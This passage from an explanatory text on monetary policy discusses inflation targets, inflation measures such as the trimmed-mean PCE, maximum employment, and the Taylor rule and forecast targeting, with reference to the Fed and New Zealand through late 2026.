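If the price index overstated inflation by a point, Greenspan's goal of zero inflation meant 1 percent on the index, only one point below 2 percent. The committee broadly agreed to bring inflation down to 2 percent and decide later whether to go further. Greenspan then warned the members that if the figure got out of the room, it would cause more trouble than any of them might anticipate. The Fed publishes its meeting transcripts only after five years, so for a long time it had a figure in mind that Congress could not use to judge it.

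The Fed did not announce an inflation goal until January 25, 2012. Ben Bernanke, who succeeded Greenspan in 2006, had long favoured one. By his account, he raised the idea in early 2009 with Barney Frank, the Democrat who chaired the House committee overseeing the Fed. Frank thought a new inflation goal would send the wrong message while so many people were losing their jobs. That year the FOMC instead began publishing its members' projections of longer-run inflation, most of which were between 1.7 and 2 percent, so the 2012 announcement can have surprised few people who followed the Fed.

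In 1996 the committee discussed 2 percent inflation on the CPI. Its 2012 goal was 2 percent on the PCE index, which allows a few tenths of a point more inflation. The committee judged this rate "most consistent over the longer run" with its mandate, which includes employment, but did not say that "stable prices" means 2 percent inflation.

### A ceiling, a range or a point

The European Central Bank has used 2 percent inflation to define price stability since 1998, but it has changed the definition twice. All three definitions apply to the euro area's harmonised consumer price index over the medium term, and they differ most in how they treat inflation that is too low.

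| Year | The ECB's wording | What inflation of 1 percent would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | An annual increase "of below 2%" | Success |
| 2003 | "Below, but close to, 2%" | Too low, though the ECB did not say by how much |
| 2021 | 2 percent, with shortfalls and overshoots equally undesirable | A miss as bad as inflation of 3 percent |

The ECB moved its aim close to 2 percent in 2003 mainly to keep a safe distance from deflation, a general fall in prices. But the word "below" still made 2 percent look like a ceiling. On that reading, the years from 2013 to 2019, when euro-area inflation averaged only about 1 percent, could count as a mild success. The new wording from the ECB's 2021 review ruled out that reading. In the same review, the ECB recommended adding homeowners' housing costs to its inflation index, which mostly leaves them out.

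A range reflects how little control a central bank has over inflation from month to month, but people have to guess which part of the range the bank is aiming for. New Zealand dealt with this in 2012 by keeping its range of 1 to 3 percent and telling the Reserve Bank to focus on the 2 percent midpoint. The Fed's target is a point with no range around it, so almost every reading is a miss, and the Fed does not say in its statement how large a miss amounts to failure.

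### Several inflation rates for the same month

The choice of measure mattered in the autumn of 2026. The PCE index rose 3.6 percent in the year to September, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). *Cutting through the Noise* (Cotton and Grzyb, 2026) compares other measures for the same month, all based on the same underlying prices.

| Measure | What it leaves out | Inflation in the year to September 2026 |
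|---|---|---|
| PCE index | Nothing | 3.6 percent |
| Core PCE | Food and energy | 3.1 percent |
| Dallas Fed trimmed mean | The largest and smallest price changes each month | 2.3 percent |
| Cotton and Grzyb's alternative trimmed means | Broadly the same, with updated methods | 2.3 to 2.5 percent |

By the first measure, the Fed was missing its goal by 1.6 percentage points and needed to act. By the Dallas Fed's measure, it was missing by 0.3 points, about as close as a central bank can expect to get. The gap between the two measures had lasted for months. The Dallas Fed's *Trimmed Mean PCE inflation rate* (2026) shows that inflation in the year to April was 3.8 percent on the full index and 2.3 percent on the trimmed mean.

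Inflation moved further from the 2 percent goal in October, with PCE inflation at 3.8 percent and core at 3.3 percent. The CPI rose 0.4 percent that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Data Show Prices Rising Ahead of January 2027 Fed Meeting* (2026), while the PCE index rose 0.3 percent. A difference of 0.1 percentage points every month would add up to more than a point over a year, though rounding can account for much of the difference in any one month.

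To calculate the trimmed mean, economists at the Dallas Fed rank the categories of consumer spending each month by how much their prices changed. They discard the bottom 24 percent and the top 31 percent, then average the rest. In March 2026, when energy prices jumped, the full PCE index rose at an annual rate of 8.3 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for core PCE and 2.9 percent for the trimmed mean.

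The trimmed mean is a poor measure of the cost of living because it can exclude things households still have to pay for, such as petrol. It is meant to estimate the trend in inflation once temporary shocks have passed. The Dallas Fed chose its cut-offs to match the trend between 1977 and 2009, and it discards more from the top than from the bottom. If large price increases have become more common since then, the measure will tend to understate the trend. Cotton and Grzyb tested for this kind of problem. One of their alternatives corrects for current economic conditions, another uses nearly 50 years of data to set the cut-offs, and a third uses only the last ten years. None came out above 2.5 percent, so old cut-offs explain little of the gap.

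In the summer of 2021 the trimmed mean was still close to 2 percent, although inflation on the full index had passed 4 percent. The trimmed mean then more than doubled over the next year and a half, so officials who relied on it in 2021 would have mistaken the start of a broad inflation for a few unusual price rises. In late 2026 the Fed's policymakers disagreed about a similar question. Some treated tariffs and supply shocks as temporary, while others feared that the effects had begun to spread.

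### The 2026 task force

Kevin Warsh announced five task forces on June 17, 2026, less than a month after becoming Federal Reserve chair. One is examining the Fed's inflation frameworks. When a reporter asked whether that task force would reconsider the 2 percent goal, Warsh said the goal would be "outside the scope", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026). He saw no reason to revisit it until the Fed had shown again that it could deliver 2 percent.

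Warsh listed "how do we measure inflation?" among the group's questions and said its work would overlap with the data task force's. When another reporter recalled that he had previously mentioned the trimmed mean, Warsh declined to prejudge the outcome but expressed interest in techniques "far more refined" than asking whether a price was core or non-core.

The Fed could therefore change its target while keeping the 2 percent figure. If the FOMC had moved the goal from the full index to the trimmed mean in September 2026, measured excess inflation would have fallen by more than a percentage point with no change in interest rates. Over many years the switch would matter less, because the Dallas Fed designed the trimmed mean to follow the trend of the full index. But officials would be choosing the new measure in a year when it made their record look better.

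Warsh has not used the trimmed mean in this way. In an August speech, he cited PCE inflation of 3.7 percent over twelve months and 4.1 percent over six (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh finally threw Wall Street some crumbs on what he's thinking*). He called the numbers concerning and said the central bank was responsible for 65 months of elevated inflation. He could have cited the lower trimmed mean as an excuse. It was 2.28 percent for July, the latest month available at the time (St. Louis Fed, FRED, 2026, *Trimmed Mean PCE Inflation Rate*).

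According to the Federal Reserve's *Inflation Frameworks* (2026), three outsiders lead the group: the economists Greg Mankiw and Thomas Sargent, and William White, a former adviser at the Bank for International Settlements. They advise the FOMC, which will make any decision. Warsh hoped that most of the task forces would finish by the end of the year. Their conclusions were still pending on November 3, when *Les cinq travaux de Warsh* (2026), a commentary from the French economic research institute OFCE, discussed what the project revealed about the new chairman's thinking.

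### Is 2 percent the right number?

Paul Volcker, who chaired the Fed when it brought down the inflation of the 1970s, wrote in 2018 that he knew of no theoretical justification for 2 percent. New Zealand's experience gives him some support. Its target, the first, came from a minister's remark, a rough correction for errors in the price index, and a rhyme. Many of the countries that followed chose 2 percent partly because others had. There are sound reasons to aim above zero, since doing so allows for errors in the index and leaves room to cut interest rates, but the calculations could as easily give 1.5 or 3 percent.

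The usual reply is that a target works as a convention. A firm setting next year's prices and a union negotiating pay both need to estimate inflation, and it helps if they expect the same rate. As with driving on the right, agreeing on a rule matters more than finding the ideal one. This is a good reason to keep a number that people already believe in, but it would support 3 percent equally well in a country that had started with 3.

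Others object that "stable" should mean zero inflation. They can point to the word's ordinary meaning and to the Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978, in which Congress set a government-wide goal of 3 percent inflation by 1983 and zero by 1988, provided that pursuing it did not impede efforts to reduce unemployment. Inflation in 1988 was about 4 percent. But Congress never wrote the zero goal into the Fed's own mandate, and by attaching that condition it accepted that jobs might justify some inflation.

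Measurement error answers the literal objection that "stable prices" means zero inflation, since prices are probably falling when measured inflation is zero. But it justifies a target of only about 1 percent. Anyone who defends the second percentage point has to say openly that true inflation of about 1 percent is worth accepting to make recessions fewer or shorter. This view is reasonable, and Yellen argued for something like it in 1996, but it is a judgment about what people should tolerate and goes beyond the meaning of "stable".

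The opposite objection is that 2 percent is too low. In 2010, Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, and two colleagues asked whether central banks should aim for 4 percent. Laurence Ball of Johns Hopkins University later argued that they should. Central banks had cut interest rates to zero in the financial crisis and kept them there for years while unemployment was high. If inflation had been two points higher beforehand, they could have cut rates by another two points.

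Higher inflation would have drawbacks in ordinary years as well. A bond that repays $1,000 in ten years would return what about $820 buys today if inflation were 2 percent, but only about $676 if it were 4 percent. New lenders would demand higher interest to compensate, but people who had already lent at a fixed rate could not. Central banks have also found partial substitutes for cutting rates, such as buying bonds and promising to keep rates low. For five years, the Fed tried a policy of following below-target inflation with somewhat higher inflation.

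The greatest worry about raising an inflation target is that people may expect the central bank to do it again. McDermott and Williams report that New Zealand's 2002 change led to an immediate rise in long-run inflation expectations. Opponents can take this as a sign that people revise their beliefs as soon as a government moves the target, but supporters would have wanted the rise, because a higher target creates room for interest-rate cuts only if people expect higher inflation. Longer-term expectations later stayed within the target range, even during the financial crisis. Still, New Zealand raised its midpoint by half a percentage point, and nobody can say with confidence that a rise of two points would go as smoothly.

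With American inflation at 3.8 percent, raising the target to 3 or 4 percent would look like giving up, as Warsh's answer implied. The Fed's interest rate was between 3.75 and 4 percent in late November 2026, so it also had room to cut. Advocates of a higher target would do better to wait until inflation has been close to 2 percent for some time. By then few people may see a need for the change, and the need may not become obvious again until a recession pushes interest rates back to zero.

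## Maximum employment, a goal without a number

Since January 2012 the FOMC has had a numerical goal for inflation but not for employment. It has none for employment because nobody can directly measure the maximum level, and because that level depends largely on things monetary policy doesn't control, such as the age of the population and how well workers' skills match the available jobs.

Both problems were visible in the summer of 2025. Fed chair Powell (2025) noted in his speech *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review* that job growth had slowed to 35,000 a month, from 168,000 a month in 2024. Unemployment was still 4.2 percent, much as it had been for a year, because tighter immigration policy had also slowed growth in the number of workers. Officials who went by job growth would have seen what looked like the start of a recession and wanted to cut interest rates, while those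 who went by unemployment would have seen little need. The job figures were also shaky, since statisticians had just lowered those for May and June by a total of 258,000.

### The natural rate of unemployment

The nearest thing economists have to a measure of maximum employment is the natural rate of unemployment, the rate at which inflation tends to stay steady. It is above zero because some people are always between jobs and others lack the skills employers want. When unemployment falls below the natural rate, employers compete harder for workers, and wages and prices rise faster.

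Economists have to infer the natural rate from the behaviour of inflation. They use a relationship called the Phillips curve, which in a simple form is

π = πᵉ − a(u − u*).

Here π and πᵉ are again actual and expected inflation, u is unemployment, u* is the natural rate, and a measures how strongly inflation responds to unemployment. Suppose people expect 2 percent inflation, unemployment is 4 percent, and inflation turns out to be 2.5 percent. If a is 0.5, the natural rate must be 5 percent. If a is 0.25, it must be 6 percent, and if a is 0.1, it must be 9 percent. When inflation barely responds to unemployment, as in the 2010s, economists can infer very little about the natural rate from the data. A jump in oil prices could also produce the extra half point of inflation, and an economist who overlooked it would overestimate the natural rate.

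Officials therefore revise their estimates a great deal. FOMC members each publish the unemployment rate they expect in the long run. In January 2012 most of these estimates were between 5.2 and 6 percent. By December 2019 the median was 4.1 percent, actual unemployment was 3.5 percent, and inflation was still below 2 percent. If the committee had adopted a fixed goal of 5.5 percent in 2012, it would have reached that goal in early 2015 and then had to stop unemployment from falling further. The difference between 5.5 and 3.5 percent is more than three million unemployed people.

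### The numbers Congress wrote in 1978

Congress had already set a numerical goal in the Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978, usually called the Humphrey-Hawkins Act. The goal was to reduce unemployment by 1983 to 4 percent among people aged 16 and over, and to 3 percent among those aged 20 and over. The provision is still in force, in the U.S. Code section titled *Medium-term economic goals and policies respecting full employment and balanced growth*. On paper, the Act's inflation goals were subordinate to its unemployment goal.

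In practice the Fed dealt with inflation first. Steelman recounts in *Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978 (Humphrey-Hawkins)* that inflation fell from more than 13 percent in 1980 to about 3 percent in 1983, while unemployment rose from about 7 percent to more than 10. Paul Volcker told senators in 1981 that 4 percent unemployment could not be reached in the short run, and that no full-employment policy would succeed "unless we take care of the inflation side". He thought the Act embodied this philosophy, but that reading is hard to reconcile with its wording.

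Congress had given nobody the means or the duty to reach the goals. The president had to include them in his annual economic report but could recommend a later date. Jimmy Carter did so in January 1980, moving the 4 percent unemployment goal to 1985. Nobody was aiming at the goals in 2018, when unemployment averaged 3.9 percent and consumer prices rose about 2.4 percent. The country had finally met the overall unemployment goal and the 3 percent inflation goal together, 35 years after the original deadline.

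### What officials believed in the 1970s

Government economists in the early 1970s also assumed that the natural rate was 4 percent. Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, examined how this and similar beliefs affected policy. He used the figures that officials had published at the time, quarter by quarter from late 1968 to 1979, instead of the revised data that previous studies had used to judge the Fed's record.

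His main interest was the output gap, the percentage difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce without overheating. The figures published at the time showed far more slack than later ones do. The error was about two percentage points in 1969 and more than ten by 1975. As much as half of the 1975 error arose because statisticians had underestimated output, and the rest because officials had overestimated the economy's potential. In 1970 officials expected potential output to grow by 4.3 percent a year, close to the 4.2 percent average growth of the previous two decades. Growth from 1970 to 1998 averaged only 2.8 percent.

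The Congressional Budget Office later put the natural rate for the early 1970s at about 6 percent. Economists at the time used a rule of thumb that each percentage point of unemployment corresponded to 3 percent of output, so a two-point error in the natural rate meant an error of about 6 percent in potential output.

Orphanides put both sets of figures into the Taylor rule, a formula for setting interest rates based on inflation and the output gap. The figures available at the time produce roughly the rates the Fed set in the 1970s, while the revised figures produce much higher ones. The errors in the output gap alone lowered the rule's rate by one to more than five percentage points.

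The FOMC's records show members reasoning this way. In August 1970, with inflation above 4 percent, they were evenly divided over whether to ease policy further. One governor argued for easing because forecasts put output 5.5 to 6 percent below potential by the following spring. The committee eased. Herbert Stein, who served on President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers, later called the belief in a 4 percent natural rate of unemployment the Council's most serious error.

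This does not prove that bad data caused the inflation of the 1970s. Other economists blame the belief that higher inflation could permanently lower unemployment. Officials also had some sense that the published figures were wrong. Throughout 1976 the Fed kept its interest rate about two points above what those figures implied, and in January 1977 the government cut its estimate of potential output by 4 percent. But by Orphanides' arithmetic, even a central bank that aims for 2 percent inflation under the Taylor rule could end up with 8 percent if it puts the natural rate of unemployment two points too low.

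### "Deviations", "shortfalls" and "departures"

The FOMC has changed its view of what to do when unemployment falls below its estimate of the natural rate, for example when unemployment is 3.5 percent, the committee puts the natural rate at 4.5 percent, and inflation is exactly 2 percent.

| Statement | Wording on employment | What the committee would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Reduce "deviations" from the maximum | Treat very low unemployment as a miss, and so as a reason to raise interest rates |
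| 2020 | Reduce "shortfalls" from the maximum | Leave rates alone unless there are signs of inflation |
| 2025 | Employment can exceed estimates of the maximum "without necessarily creating risks to price stability" | Leave rates alone, but raise them early if the tight labour market threatens prices |

The 2020 version drew on the experience of the previous decade, when unemployment fell well below most estimates of the natural rate without pushing inflation up to 2 percent. Powell said then that the one-word change "may appear subtle" but reflected a belief that a strong job market need not set off inflation. Brookings' *The Fed does listen* describes the main objection. Former Fed economists William English and Brian Sack thought it unwise for a committee to limit its ability to act before inflation appears, because interest rates take time to work. Employ America (2025), which campaigns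 for full employment, wanted to keep "shortfalls" and credited it with helping bring about the rapid recovery from the 2020 recession.

The committee removed the word "shortfalls" in August 2025. Powell said the committee had never meant it to rule out acting early, and that people had not always read it as intended. The misreading was understandable, since "shortfalls" can only mean too little employment.

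The wording probably explains little of the Fed's slow response to the inflation of 2021. The Fed kept its rate near zero until March 2022, when inflation had passed 6 percent. Powell attributes the delay to a forecast, shared by most central banks and private analysts, that inflation would soon subside. In September 2020 the committee had also promised to hold its rate near zero until the labour market reached maximum employment, which constrained it more directly than one word in a statement of principles. The ECB had no such word in its strategy and first raised its rate four months after the Fed.

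The 2025 statement also defines maximum employment as the highest level the economy can sustain "in a context of price stability". Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Fed, had asked for something like this. The definition makes sense, because a boom that ends in high inflation and then a recession does workers little good. But it also means the committee judges employment partly by inflation. If a tight labour market pushes prices up too fast, employment was by definition above its maximum.

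*The FOMC's new policy strategy statement is an improvement* criticizes the new text for not connecting maximum employment to any figure. Before 2020, the committee's statements referred readers to the members' estimates of longer-run unemployment. Members still publish those estimates, but the committee no longer mentions them when it explains its goal.

### The third goal

The Federal Reserve Act's third goal, moderate long-term interest rates, has had even less attention. The usual explanation is that stable prices should keep these rates moderate, because people who lend for ten or thirty years want compensation for the inflation they expect. Ben Bernanke described such rates in 2010 as "generally the byproduct of price stability", according to Axios' *Why everybody's talking about the Fed's "third mandate"* (2025).

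In September 2025 Stephen Miran, President Trump's nominee for Fed governor, told senators that Congress had "wisely tasked" the Fed with all three goals, including moderate long-term interest rates. Bond investors noticed because, if the Fed pursued that third goal directly, it might buy more long-term bonds or even cap their yields, as the Bank of Japan has done. The Fed held long-term government bond yields to about 2.5 percent from 1942 to 1951, which made inflation hard to control.

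Miran soon played down the remark. According to MNI's *FED*, he said in October that he had only been reciting the statute, that he expected moderate long-term rates to follow from the other two goals, and that the third goal was not influencing his policy views. But he had quoted the law correctly, and an official who did want to push down mortgage rates could quote it too, though they would have to explain why "moderate" means "low".

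### New Zealand's second goal

New Zealand added an employment goal to its long-established inflation target and later removed it. In March 2018, a new agreement between the finance minister and the governor kept the inflation target at 1 to 3 percent and required monetary policy to support "maximum levels of sustainable employment" (Reserve Bank of New Zealand, 2018). Parliament then put the goal into law. In later instructions to the bank, reproduced by interest.co.nz, the government used almost the same words as the Fed, stating that maximum employment was "not directly measurable" and that policymakers should consider a broad range of indicators.

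People disagreed from the start about the lack of a numerical employment target. An NZ Herald editorial argued that a number focuses a central bank much more sharply than words do. Scoop's *McDermott says RBNZ limited in its ability to influence underlying employment trends* reports that John McDermott, a senior official at the bank, thought it "helpful" not to have one because no single indicator captures employment.

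The employment goal did not stop the bank from fighting inflation. Inflation peaked at 7.3 percent in 2022, and by May 2023 the bank had raised its interest rate from 0.25 to 5.5 percent. A new government still repealed the goal in December 2023. Its finance minister, Nicola Willis, argued that having two unranked goals made a policy error more likely, as Scoop's *Government Renews RBNZ Focus On Inflation* reports. The New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2023) advised the government to leave the law alone and rank the goals in its instructions to the bank. The bank said the second goal had made no material difference to its decisions, because inflation and employment had been too high together or too low together.

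The bank's chief economist, Paul Conway, later qualified that account. RNZ (2025) quotes him as saying that raising rates earlier or more aggressively might have reduced inflation sooner but could have conflicted with the employment goal. He added that the data available at the time would have made such a move difficult anyway. The goal may have delayed the bank a little, but nobody can say by how much.

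There is also no good evidence that repealing the employment goal led to job losses. *A Tale of Two Strategies* (2026), a submission by the Australian Council of Trade Unions, estimates that about 145,000 more Australians would be unemployed if Australia had followed New Zealand's path. But New Zealand's government was also cutting spending, and the central bank had finished raising its rate to 5.5 percent before the goal was repealed.

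The opposition Labour Party promised in August 2026 to restore the employment goal, and economists expected this to have little effect on interest rates, according to BusinessDesk's *Reserve Bank dual mandate not expected to move interest rate dial*. The governing parties won 67 of 131 seats in the preliminary count of November's election, according to EconoTimes' *New Zealand Vote May Lower RBNZ Mandate Risk, FXStreet Says* (2026). One of them, New Zealand First, also wants to restore the goal.

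### Does the number crowd out the other goal?

Anyone can check whether inflation is 2 percent, but because the Fed has not specified a number for maximum employment, nobody can show that employment is below it. Officials might naturally concentrate on inflation, where a miss is visible. Some people think they should. The New Zealand Treasury cited the view that putting more weight on the better-measured goal reduces policy errors. Ruth Richardson, a former New Zealand finance minister, favours a single inflation goal because it gives "a clear yardstick", as quoted in Farrar's *Ruth calls it straight* (2026).

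The Fed's record doesn't fit this story well. Steelman notes that the FOMC did not refer to maximum employment in its post-meeting statements until September 2010, but this was still more than a year before the committee adopted its inflation number. In December 2012, with that number in place, the committee promised to keep its rate near zero at least until unemployment fell to 6.5 percent, provided that it expected inflation of no more than 2.5 percent. It cut rates in September 2025 because it was worried about jobs, although inflation was well above 2 percent. The Humphrey-Hawkins Act also fits the theory poorly, because employment then had both a number and legal priority and still came second.

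The lack of a number matters more when outsiders try to hold the Fed to account. With inflation at 3.8 percent, the committee cannot deny that it has missed its goal, but when unemployment is high, it can raise its estimate of the natural rate and make the miss look smaller. FOMC members' estimates of longer-run unemployment did rise after the 2008 financial crisis, and their later fall suggests that they had risen too far. The members may have been sincere, but outsiders had no fixed target to judge them against.

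A fixed employment target would be a poor remedy because the estimates have been wrong by about two points in both directions. The committee could instead publish a range for maximum employment with each year's statement and explain every change, so that critics could at least ask why the range had moved.

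## From an inflation target to an interest-rate decision

A central bank with an inflation target still has to decide how fast to reach it and how much output to give up to do so. In late November 2026, inflation was 3.8 percent and the FOMC's target was 2 percent. Raising the interest rate by either a quarter or half a point was consistent with that target. Investors expected a quarter of a point on December 9, but Xinhua reported that one governor, Christopher Waller, had signalled that he could support half a point.

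### Weighing inflation against output

Economists describe this kind of choice with a loss function, a formula that scores how far the economy is from where the central bank wants it to be. The standard version is

L = (π − π*)² + λy².

Here π is inflation, π* is the target, and y is the output gap in percent, which is negative when the economy has slack. λ is the weight the central bank puts on output relative to inflation. Because the formula squares each gap, a miss of two points counts four times as much as a miss of one, and inflation below the target counts as much as an equal miss above it.

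Suppose inflation is 4 percent, the target is 2 percent, and lowering inflation by one point reduces output by one point for a year. The table shows the loss from three policies under three weights.

| Policy | Inflation | Output gap | Loss if λ = 0.25 | Loss if λ = 1 | Loss if λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave inflation alone | 4 percent | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Go halfway | 3 percent | −1 percent | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |
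| Go all the way | 2 percent | −2 percent | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Suppose three committees have the same inflation target but give employment different weights. The one with a weight of 0.25 would bring inflation all the way back to target, the one with a weight of 1 would bring it halfway back, and the one with a weight of 4 would leave it where it is. Congress has never given the Fed a weight, and the FOMC has never published one. The FOMC's promise of a "balanced approach" rules out a weight of zero but little else.

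### The forecast as a target

The table ignores time, which is a central bank's main practical difficulty. Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, worked out what the delay implies, using a small model. Leaving out random shocks, its core is

πₜ₊₁ = πₜ + αyₜ

yₜ₊₁ = βyₜ − γ(iₜ − πₜ).

By the second line, a higher real interest rate this year reduces output next year, which by the first line reduces inflation the year after. The central bank therefore can't do anything today to change inflation this year or next. If it cares only about inflation, it should set the rate so that its inflation forecast for two years ahead equals the target. The forecast becomes an intermediate target, which the bank uses because it can't control inflation directly. The bank should raise its rate when the forecast is above 2 percent and cut it when the forecast is below.

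A bank that also cares about output should close only part of the gap between inflation and its target each year. In Svensson's model, the bank should aim for a miss two years ahead that is a fraction c of the miss it expects next year, and c rises with λ, the weight on output. With the same one-for-one trade-off as in the table, and future losses counting as much as present ones, weights of 0.25, 1 and 4 give values for c of about 0.17, 0.38 and 0.61. If the bank expects 4 percent inflation next year, it should aim for 2.3, 2.8 or 3.2 percent the year after, and for 2.1, 2.3 or 2.7 percent the year after that. Even the committee with a weight of 4 acts here, because any excess inflation it tolerated would add to its losses every year. The time horizon therefore depends largely on the weight, so a central bank that promises to return to target "over the medium term" reveals something about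 how much it cares about output.

Svensson also thought that forecasts would make central banks easier to hold to account. Outsiders who judge a bank by actual inflation have to wait about two years, and the bank can then blame events it could not have foreseen. They can compare a published forecast with the target the same day. Because the bank makes the forecast itself, Svensson proposed that banks publish their models and analysis so that outside forecasters could check them.

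New Zealand's early record shows why a central bank's forecasts should be checked against outcomes. Christainsen (1997), in *The Role of Forecasting in Meeting Inflation Targets*, compared the Reserve Bank's forecasts with actual inflation six quarters later. The average error was half a percentage point, which he found encouraging. But of the 13 forecasts he lists, made between February 1992 and March 1995, 12 were too low. All except the first were within the bank's target range of 0 to 2 percent, although inflation later reached 2.3 percent. A bank that acts on its forecasts should usually forecast inflation within its target range, but those forecasts should be too high about as often as they are too low.

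If the Fed stopped publishing its projections, outsiders would lose the quickest way to see how patient the committee means to be about returning inflation to 2 percent. In June, the median FOMC member expected inflation of 3.6 percent in 2026 and 2.3 percent in 2027, and a reporter told Kevin Warsh that most members did not expect to reach 2 percent until 2028. According to the Federal Reserve's transcript, Warsh submitted no projections and has long had doubts about them in their present form.

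### The Taylor rule in October 2026

Svensson (2002), in *Inflation Targeting*, distinguished a targeting rule, which specifies what the central bank should achieve, from an instrument rule, which specifies how to set the interest rate. The Taylor rule is the best-known instrument rule. In its original form it is

i = r* + π + 0.5(π − π*) + 0.5y,

where i is the central bank's interest rate and r* is the neutral real rate, the rate after inflation that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it down. Each extra point of inflation raises the prescribed rate by a point and a half. If it raised the rate by less than a point, the real rate would fall as inflation rose, and borrowing would become cheaper just when the central bank wanted people to borrow less.

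In September 2026, PCE inflation was 3.6 percent. With a 2 percent target, an output gap of zero and Taylor's 1993 assumption of a 2 percent neutral real rate, the rule gives 2 + 3.6 + 0.8 = 6.4 percent. FOMC members' projections in recent years have implied a neutral real rate nearer 1 percent, which lowers the result to 5.4 percent. The table repeats the calculation for the two other inflation measures that *Cutting through the Noise* reports for the same month.

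| Inflation measure, year to September 2026 | Reading | Rule's rate if r* is 2 percent | Rule's rate if r* is 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCE index | 3.6 percent | 6.40 percent | 5.40 percent |
| Core PCE | 3.1 percent | 5.65 percent | 4.65 percent |
| Dallas Fed trimmed mean | 2.3 percent | 4.45 percent | 3.45 percent |

The 3.7 percent inflation that Warsh cited in August gives 6.55 or 5.55 percent, and October's 3.8 percent gives 6.7 or 5.7.

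On October 28 the FOMC kept its rate between 3.75 and 4 percent. That was at least 1.4 percentage points too low based on the full index, but between half a point too low and half a point too high based on the trimmed mean. The committee said it wanted more information before deciding what would bring inflation back to 2 percent in good time. Warsh said in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) that financial conditions had tightened since the Fed raised its rate in September, but that he was "unwilling and unable to call them tight".

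Different versions of the rule also give different interest rates. *Monetary Rules Report* (2026) compared four rules in April 2026, two of the Taylor type and two based on total spending in the economy, and their rates ranged from 3.53 to 4.66 percent. The Fed's own version of the Taylor rule uses core inflation because it predicts future overall inflation better than overall inflation itself does. This version also replaces the output gap with the gap between unemployment and its estimated long-run rate.

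### Why committees don't simply follow the formula

Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, thought it practically impossible for policymakers to follow any formula mechanically, but he wanted to preserve the idea of a rule. Central bankers mostly agree that they can't follow one mechanically. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* (2026), part of its July report to Congress, points out that simple rules respond to very few variables and depend on two numbers nobody can observe, the neutral rate and the long-run unemployment rate. Orphanides showed that misjudging the long-run unemployment rate did great harm in the 1970s. The first-difference rule avoids both numbers by adjusting last quarter's interest rate for inflation and the change in unemployment, but research suggests that it often makes employment and inflation more volatile.

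The rules also do not account for how long the inflation and unemployment gaps are likely to last, as the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* (2025) notes. Prices of petrol and other energy goods rose 9.2 percent in September 2026 alone because of the Iran war and restrictions on shipping, according to Xinhua's *U.S. inflation accelerates in September on higher energy prices* (2026). If energy prices stay where they are, that jump will drop out of annual inflation after twelve months, before a higher interest rate has had its full effect. The Taylor rule still prescribes the same response as it would if wages and rents had pushed up inflation.

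It can also produce impossible answers. During the pandemic recession the standard rule called for interest rates far below zero.

The rules are still useful. *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy* (2023) measured how closely nine countries' interest rates followed such rules, using the data that policymakers had at the time. Economies were steadier when policy was closer to a rule, mainly because inflation was steadier. The timing gave some evidence that the policy caused the stability, though rules are also easier to follow in calm times. A sensible use of the Taylor rule is to make officials explain why they depart from it. In October 2026, a member who preferred 4 percent to the rule's 5.4 percent had to believe that much of the inflation would pass, that the neutral rate was low, or that the economy had hidden slack.

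### Bands and exemptions

Even a bank with good forecasts will miss its target fairly often. If forecast errors average half a point, as New Zealand's did, and follow a bell curve, a bank that aims at the middle of a band that extends one point in each direction will miss the band about one time in nine. A band lets outsiders see which misses are large enough to need explaining. But a breach matters more to the bank's reputation than to the economy. With a ceiling of 2 percent, inflation of 1.9 percent counts as a success and 2.1 percent as a failure, although the loss function assigns them nearly the same value.

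Exemptions deal with supply shocks, events such as a bad harvest or an oil embargo that raise prices and reduce output together. A higher interest rate would bring inflation down but make the fall in output worse. New Zealand's 1996 agreement, which Christainsen reproduces, listed the shocks that could justify inflation outside the range:

- changes in import or export prices;
- changes in sales tax and other indirect taxes;
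- natural disasters and livestock disease;
- changes in government charges;
- the effect of interest rates on the price index itself, since a rate rise to fight inflation would otherwise have added to measured inflation.

The bank had to estimate how much each shock had added to prices and explain how it would keep the effect temporary.

A later tax increase shows the idea working well. In October 2010 New Zealand raised its sales tax from 12.5 to 15 percent, and inflation reached 5.3 percent in the year to June 2011. The Reserve Bank did not raise its interest rate in response, and had cut it in March after an earthquake in Christchurch. By December inflation had fallen to 1.8 percent.

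A tax increase is an easy case because everyone knows its size and date. In August 2025 Powell called it a "reasonable base case" that tariffs would raise American prices only once, but he warned that the increase could take time and might set off more lasting inflation. Core inflation rose from 2.9 percent then to 3.3 percent by October 2026, when the Fed was still attributing part of it to supply shocks, mostly in energy. Each explanation was plausible when officials gave it, but inflation had by then been above 2 percent for more than five years. The Fed has no list of permitted exemptions and no limit on how long an exemption can last.

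### Average inflation targeting, 2020–2025

Under ordinary inflation targeting, a central bank does not correct for past misses. If inflation is 1.5 percent for five years, the bank still aims for 2 percent in the sixth, and prices stay about 2.4 percent lower than if it had hit the target throughout. A make-up strategy tries to close that gap, here by aiming for about 2.5 percent inflation over the next five years.

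The purpose is to help a central bank that can't cut its interest rate further because the rate is already near zero. The bank can still lower the real rate by persuading people to expect more inflation later. The Fed had been in that position for seven years after 2008, and its officials expected even a mild recession to put it there again. Inflation had averaged a little under 1.5 percent since the committee adopted its 2 percent goal, and officials worried that people would come to expect less than 2 percent permanently.

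In August 2020 the FOMC announced that it would seek inflation that "averages 2 percent over time". If inflation had been persistently below 2 percent, the committee would probably aim for inflation "moderately above 2 percent for some time". It did not say how many years the average covered or how far above 2 percent counted as "moderately". It also did not promise to follow inflation above 2 percent with inflation below 2 percent, so the policy made up only for shortfalls.

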